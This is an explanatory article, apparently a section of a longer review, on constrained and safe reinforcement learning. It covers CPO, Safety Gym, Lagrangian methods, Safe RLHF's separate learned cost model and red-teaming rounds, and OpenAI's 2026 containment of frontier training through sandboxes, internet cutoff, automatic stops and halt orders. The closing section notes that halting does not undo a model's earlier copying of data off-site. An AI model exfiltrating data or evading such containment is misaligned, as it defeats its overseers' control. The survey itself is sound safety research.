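Achiam and colleagues tested CPO on simulated robots, using policy networks with two hidden layers. In the Circle tasks, the safe area is a strip much narrower than the circle that earns the most reward, and no walls mark its edges. In the Gather tasks, the agent earns 10 points for each apple and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb. A point mass and an ant robot did both tasks, and a simple humanoid did only Circle. Each algorithm ran with 5 random seeds for the point mass and 10 for the other robots.

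One baseline was TRPO without any cost limit. It broke the limits, which confirmed that the tasks involved a real conflict between reward and safety. The other was a Lagrangian method, which subtracts a weighted cost from the reward and adjusts the weight after each round:

new weight = old weight + learning rate × (cost − cost limit), but never below 0.

This weight carries over from round to round, so it can lag behind the correct value, which is 1 in the two-parameter example. With a weight of 0.2, the agent would take the step (0.062, 0.078) and exceed the limit. With a weight of 3, it would take the step (−0.089, 0.045), cutting cost more than necessary and losing reward.

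CPO kept the cost near its limit in all five tasks, and almost exactly at the limit for the point mass. The Lagrangian method usually ended with a safe policy but often exceeded the limit or overcorrected during training. In Ant-Circle, its cost stayed near the limit until the ant learned to run, at around iteration 350, and then rose sharply because the method's weight on cost did not increase fast enough. Starting with a weight of 1,000 kept the point mass safe but could substantially reduce its reward.

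Except in the point mass's Gather task, these comparisons measure the shaped cost, which is higher than the true cost. In a separate test that measured the true cost, CPO without cost shaping came close to satisfying the limit, and shaping removed most of the remaining excess. CPO also needed some tuning, because with one setting of the method that estimates cost advantages, it greatly overestimated the cost gradient for the ant and humanoid and took unsafe steps.

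### Safety Gym reverses the ranking

Two years later, Ray and colleagues, including Achiam, compared CPO with Lagrangian methods on a larger set of tasks. Their benchmark, Safety Gym, has three robots: a point that turns and moves, a two-wheeled car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each robot has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it has to avoid hazardous areas on the ground, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. Each combination of robot and task has two difficulty levels with constraints, which makes 18 environments. The layout changes randomly every episode, so the robot cannot memorize a safe route.

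Each step with an unsafe interaction had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Ray and colleagues trained each algorithm with three random seeds per environment, for 10 million steps with the point and car and 100 million with Doggo. They reported three measures relative to PPO, a common algorithm without cost limits. Return is the total reward at the end of training, violation is how far the final cost exceeds the limit, and cost rate is the average cost per step throughout training.

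| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO (no cost limit) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO (no cost limit) | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |

CPO earned more than twice the return of TRPO-Lagrangian, but its final cost was far over the limit. Ray and colleagues rank any agent that breaks the limit below every agent that stays within it, so CPO's higher return does not count in its favor. On Doggo, CPO's violation was 1.065, slightly larger than PPO's. The Lagrangian methods kept Doggo close to the limit but earned almost no reward, so none of the constrained algorithms taught it to walk safely.

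Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's result to approximation errors, which seem to have kept it from fully satisfying the limit in nearly all environments. They did not test this explanation separately. They infer that Safety Gym is harder than the 2017 tasks and state that the success of the Lagrangian methods, which also use approximations, contradicts the earlier finding. They tuned every algorithm by hand and ran CPO without the failure predictor that the 2017 paper used for cost shaping. The predictor might have narrowed the gap, although CPO had come close to its limits without it in 2017.

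Both CPO and the Lagrangian methods have another problem. They learn about danger from the costs they incur and don't reuse old experience, so, as Ray and colleagues point out, they need to keep having unsafe experiences to learn from.

### Better Lagrangian methods and a safer trust region

Achiam writes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that Safety Gym exposed the limits of CPO and prompted a change of direction. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel then proposed PID Lagrangian methods in a 2020 paper, named after the proportional, integral and derivative terms that engineers use in controllers such as thermostats. The ordinary Lagrangian weight is an integral term because it adds up past violations. It keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, even if the cost is already falling quickly, so the agent tends to swing between too much caution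 and too little. A proportional term reduces these swings by responding to the size of the current violation. A derivative term responds to how fast the cost is rising, so it can act before the agent crosses the limit. Achiam reports that this small change made training on Safety Gym much more stable.

Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2024) revisit the trust region in *Embedding Safety into RL*. They argue that CPO's cost oscillates around the limit because its cost estimates are noisy and because the constraint has no effect until the policy is close to the limit. In the two-parameter example, if the cost starts 0.08 below the limit, CPO takes the full unconstrained step of (0.071, 0.071) and ends up only 0.009 below it. A small error in the next estimate could then push the cost over the limit.

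Their algorithm, C-TRPO, adds a term to the KL divergence that grows more steeply as the expected cost approaches the limit, which shrinks the trust region in the direction that raises cost. With their recommended settings, the step in the example becomes about (0.007, 0.097), which uses much less of the remaining margin. If C-TRPO could calculate this region exactly and started from a safe policy, it would never exceed the limit. In practice it estimates expected costs, so it still needs a recovery step. When the cost exceeds the limit, C-TRPO reduces it to 80 percent of the limit before optimizing reward again.

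Milosevic and colleagues compared C-TRPO with nine other methods on eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym, with five seeds each. They measured cost regret, the sum of all violations during training. C-TRPO had less cost regret than CPO on six of the eight tasks. The difference was large for an ant with a speed limit (244 against CPO's 1,324, with nearly the same reward), but small for a point robot navigating to goals (2,460 against 2,532). On a car task with buttons, C-TRPO did slightly worse than CPO. The recovery rule accounts for only part of the improvement, because C-TRPO without it still had less regret than CPO with it.

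Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) give a more recent comparison in *CSPO*, which presents a Lagrangian method with an extra correction that acts only while the cost is over the limit. The correction is weaker where the cost is more sensitive to the policy's parameters, to avoid overshooting. They tested CSPO on nine Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25 and five seeds. The table gives the return and cost near the end of training for four of the tasks.

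| Algorithm | Ant: return / cost | Hopper: return / cost | PointGoal: return / cost | CarGoal: return / cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 3,056 / 19.6 | 1,639 / 28.1 | 22.6 / 26.9 | 26.7 / 27.4 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 3,134 / 24.3 | 607 / 22.6 | 21.8 / 22.0 | 27.7 / 26.8 |
| PID Lagrangian | 3,190 / 25.3 | 1,579 / 21.4 | 6.4 / 25.1 | 6.2 / 24.6 |
| C-TRPO | 3,043 / 18.0 | 1,597 / 23.2 | 19.3 / 24.8 | 23.1 / 28.3 |
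| CSPO | 3,232 / 24.5 | 1,692 / 7.1 | 23.8 / 23.7 | 27.1 / 24.0 |

CPO does better here than its 2019 results suggest. On three of these tasks it exceeded the cost limit by no more than about 3 points, with competitive returns. It did worse on CarButton, where its cost was 33.3. The PID Lagrangian method stayed close to the limit on the two navigation tasks in the table, but its return was only about a quarter of CPO's. C-TRPO exceeded the limit on CarGoal, and its cost was 34.8 on CarButton.

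CSPO's final policies stayed under the limit on all nine tasks, although Belouadah and colleagues chose the strength of its correction separately for walking and navigation tasks. CSPO was less safe during training, averaging 66 violations per run in PointGoal, compared with 112 for PPO-Lagrangian.

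## 2016 to 2026: How AI safety research used these ideas

Safe exploration became part of a wider research agenda when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included it among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behavior by poorly designed AI systems. The paper's running example is a robot that cleans offices. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it clean faster, or hide messes instead of removing them. It might need more human feedback than people have time to give, or bring habits from the office to a factory floor, where they are dangerous. Safe exploration means that the robot should experiment with ways of mopping but never try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

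A designer can sometimes rule out such accidents by hand. For example, a helicopter learning to fly can have a fixed routine that makes it climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues point out that this works only if the designer knows everything that could go wrong, which is unlikely for an agent that runs a power grid.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts the more general methods into six groups, including learning from demonstrations, practicing in simulation and asking a person to check risky actions. Another group is bounded exploration, in which the agent may do anything inside a region where even the worst action causes limited or repairable harm. The paper cites work by Moldovan and Abbeel and by Turchetta and colleagues for the idea of staying where actions are reversible, and a 2016 paper by Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig for using separate functions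 for safety and performance.

Amodei and colleagues also wanted to test agents in a suite of simulated environments with varied dangers that a clever agent could predict but a careless one would run into. They named the Mars simulation in Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 paper as an existing example, but warned that an agent might learn only the peculiarities of one simulation.

The agenda cites neither the SafeOpt paper nor Altman's book on constrained MDPs. SafeOpt's ideas entered it only indirectly, through work by Berkenkamp and Turchetta that built on SafeOpt.

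Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) followed a year later. Achiam and colleagues cite the 2012 paper and the 2016 agenda together when explaining that a factory robot learning by trial and error could injure people nearby. The papers also share authors. Abbeel co-wrote the 2012 and 2017 papers, and Achiam and Amodei wrote the 2019 Safety Gym paper with Alex Ray. John Schulman, a co-author of the agenda, was lead author of TRPO, the algorithm that CPO extends.

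### An island and a box

In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), Leike and colleagues built a set of small grid environments that each test one safety problem. They list three ways to define safe exploration: being able to return to a safe state with high probability (as in the 2012 paper), always achieving a minimum reward, and satisfying a separate constraint. They used the third definition for their test.

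In this test, a robot has to cross an island to reach a goal without entering the water, which would break it. At every step the robot receives its distance to the nearest water, and this distance has to stay above zero even during learning. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms, Rainbow and A2C, for a million steps. Both learned to reach the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times. Neither algorithm could use the distance as a constraint, so the experiment demonstrates the problem without testing a solution. Leike and colleagues mention CPO as one possible remedy.

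Reversibility appears in a different environment, which tests for side effects. The agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and a box blocks its way. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it can no longer be moved, while a longer route leaves it where the agent could push it back. A performance score hidden from the agent subtracts 10 points for a box in a corner and 5 for one against a wall. Neither algorithm took into account whether the box could be moved back. Reversibility here means that the agent can restore its surroundings, rather than that it can return home, as in the 2012 paper.

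Leike and colleagues suggest that safe exploration may be less urgent than problems like side effects, where the reward itself is wrong. An agent has an incentive to overcome obstacles to earning reward, but no incentive to correct a faulty reward. This argument is weaker for safe exploration than for other obstacles, because the agent may have to cause damage before it learns to avoid it. The island robots learned to avoid the water only after more than 100 of them had broken.

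Researchers still use the island as a test. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) includes it along with two Safety Gym tasks, a driving simulator and a robot hand that turns a pen.

### The 2019 case for constraints

By 2019 researchers still had no agreed definition of safe exploration. Ray and colleagues proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the main formalism for it. They expected the problem to grow. Most training took place in simulators, where mistakes are harmless, but they thought human behavior would be too hard to simulate and developers would start to train agents in the real world. Besides robots and power grids, they worried about systems that give false answers about medical emergencies or recommend extremist content.

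Ray and colleagues argue that a designer should specify the task and the safety requirements separately, as a list of "do"s and a list of "don't"s. Constraints suit the second list because engineers already make systems safe by keeping them away from hazardous conditions. Ray and colleagues do not argue for any particular algorithm.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a blog post by the same three researchers, illustrates the advantage of constraints with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If a trip pays $10, and reckless driving allows four more trips a day but causes one extra collision every ten days, recklessness earns $400 for each extra collision, so it is profitable if the fine is below $400. If the fare doubles, the fine has to double too. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm raises the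 fine until the car meets it.

A fixed fine also does nothing to keep the collision rate down while the car is learning, even if it produces a safe driver in the end. Ray and colleagues add that below some level, reducing costs further usually no longer makes a system usefully safer. A cost limit can specify that level, but methods that balance several objectives have no standard way to do so.

### Does a cost function only move the problem?

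Many AI safety researchers were more concerned with alignment, the problem of making an agent behave as its user intends. A designer who can write the wrong reward function can also write the wrong cost function. The designer of a self-driving car, for example, might count collisions with other cars but forget about cyclists. Critics could therefore object that constrained reinforcement learning only moves the alignment problem from the reward to the cost.

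Ray and colleagues reply to this objection that methods for learning a reward function from human judgments can also learn a cost function, so nobody has to write it by hand. They also expect cost functions to be easier to reuse than reward functions. A reward function for assembling one product is of little use for assembling another, but a rule against hitting people applies to both. In 2019 this reuse was a conjecture, and the blog post listed combining constraints with human preferences as an open problem.

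The reply does not fully answer the objection, because a learned cost function can be wrong too. Researchers would need experiments to find out how often it is wrong and whether it works better than a single reward.

### Safe RLHF: learned costs for language models

Language models provided such an experiment. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce responses with a high predicted reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful but a refusal is less harmful.

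*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness. Crowdworkers labeled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as violence, privacy violations and self-harm. They also ranked responses to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The crowdworkers agreed on 69.0 percent of helpfulness judgments and 66.5 percent of safety judgments, compared with 61.7 percent when they gave one overall preference.

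The safety labels give the cost a meaningful zero point, which rankings alone could not provide. In the cost model, the probability that a response is harmful is 1 / (1 + e^(−cost)). A cost of 0 means a 50 percent probability, a cost of 2 means 88 percent and a cost of −2 means 12 percent.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to ensure with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average:

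maximize the average reward, subject to
average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d is a number that the developer chooses to make the limit stricter or looser. CPO also limits an average, but here the average can hide more, because harmless responses have negative costs. If nine responses have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 8, the average is −0.1. With d at 0 the model meets the limit, although the tenth response is almost certainly harmful.

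A Lagrangian method enforces the limit. The training objective is

(reward − λ × cost) / (1 + λ),

where λ is the adjustable weight on cost. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the size of the updates steady. At a weight of 1, reward and cost count equally, and at a weight of 9, cost makes up 90 percent of the objective.

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and repeated the whole process three times. From the second round on, they also attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful responses. On the team's own evaluation prompts, the share of responses that crowdworkers labeled harmful fell from 53.08 percent to 2.45 percent. In human evaluations, the model's Elo score for helpfulness, a rating calculated from pairwise comparisons, rose by 364 points. On the usual Elo scale, this means evaluators would prefer the new model's response to the original's about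 89 percent of the time.

These gains come from three rounds of new data as well as from the constraint, so a comparison with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 is a better test of the constraint. Weights of at most 0.5 or at least 5 improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still worse than the adjustable weight, according to comparisons by the language model GPT-4. Achiam and colleagues had the same difficulty with fixed penalties when they trained their simulated ant.

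The results also show that learned costs only partly answer the objection about alignment. In the third round, the cost model correctly classified only 85.88 percent of test responses as safe or unsafe. People still had to decide what to treat as harmful, and one of the 14 harm categories covers discussions of divisive topics and political ideologies, which many users would not consider harmful. Because Dai and colleagues trained a new cost model in each round, they did not test whether a cost function can carry over to another task.

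The cost limit in Safe RLHF serves to make the finished model safe. This also differs from safe exploration in the sense of the 2012 paper, which is about avoiding harm during training, such as the loss of a rover. Harmful responses during Safe RLHF training reach only researchers and crowdworkers, and the team deliberately provoked such responses to collect data.

### Older roots than CPO

Dai and colleagues describe Safe RLHF as the first method to combine safe reinforcement learning with RLHF. They cite Altman for the constrained MDP and a 2017 paper on limiting risk by Chow and colleagues for their objective. They cite neither CPO nor the 2019 proposal, although they addressed a problem that the OpenAI researchers had listed as open. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) also traces the method to Altman and Chow.

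Safe RLHF doesn't use CPO's bound on cost changes, its trust-region update or its recovery step. It uses the KL divergence as a penalty for moving away from the model at the start of the round, which is standard in RLHF.

Safe RLHF is closer to the Lagrangian method that CPO competed with than to CPO itself. *BeaverTails* (2023), from an overlapping team, refers to the algorithm in Safe RLHF as PPO-Lagrangian, and *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) uses nearly the same name. A method called PPO-Lagrangian had kept much closer to the cost limits than CPO on Safety Gym. PPO and CPO both developed from TRPO, so Safe RLHF shares an origin with CPO but is not derived from it.

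Later methods keep the separate reward and cost but mostly change how they enforce the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) is an exception, since it applies the original scheme to models that process images as well as text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* goes back to a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes three more variants:

| Method | Change from Safe RLHF |
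|---|---|
| SafeDPO (2025) | Solves the constrained problem with supervised learning |
| HC-RLHF (2025) | Replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence safety guarantee |
| RAD (2026) | Constrains the distribution of costs instead of the average |

RAD most directly addresses the problem that an average can hide a few very harmful responses. HC-RLHF uses a framework by Philip Thomas and colleagues. This links it to the 2016 agenda, in which Amodei and colleagues cited earlier work by Thomas on policy updates that are good with high probability.

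The 2026 paper's own method, LARA, applies the trade-off between reward and cost while the language model is generating a response, so a developer can use it without changing the model's weights.

### Containment at OpenAI in 2026

Harm during training has since become a practical concern for developers of the most capable models. In October 2026, after a series of incidents, OpenAI said it would no longer let these models access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*).

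OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for research, internal use and public release. During research, OpenAI keeps models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments). According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026), work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

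OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. The company's long-term aim is a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, like those in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI acknowledges that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

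These measures have parallels in safe exploration research, though OpenAI may not have taken them from there. A sandbox resembles the bounded exploration of the 2016 agenda, because the model can try anything inside a space where its mistakes should do little harm. The protection depends on the boundary, much as Moldovan and Abbeel's guarantee depends on the agent's belief about the world.

The order to halt resembles the recall in the 2012 paper, but it does not require the model to be able to return to its starting state. Halting a model prevents further actions without undoing earlier ones, so if the model has already copied data to an outside computer, the data stay there.

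With a cost limit like CPO's, a developer could assign a cost to each contact with the internet and accept a small number of contacts on average. OpenAI's automatic stop is instead triggered by a single contact. This is closer to SafeOpt's threshold, which applies to every trial.

In 2019, OpenAI's researchers expected training to move out of simulators and into the real world. In their Safety Gym post, they mentioned barriers and automatic shutdown as simple protections for a factory robot, but warned that such physical measures would not always be possible for more general systems. However, OpenAI has now cut off training of its most capable models from the live internet and relies on digital barriers and shutdown switches.
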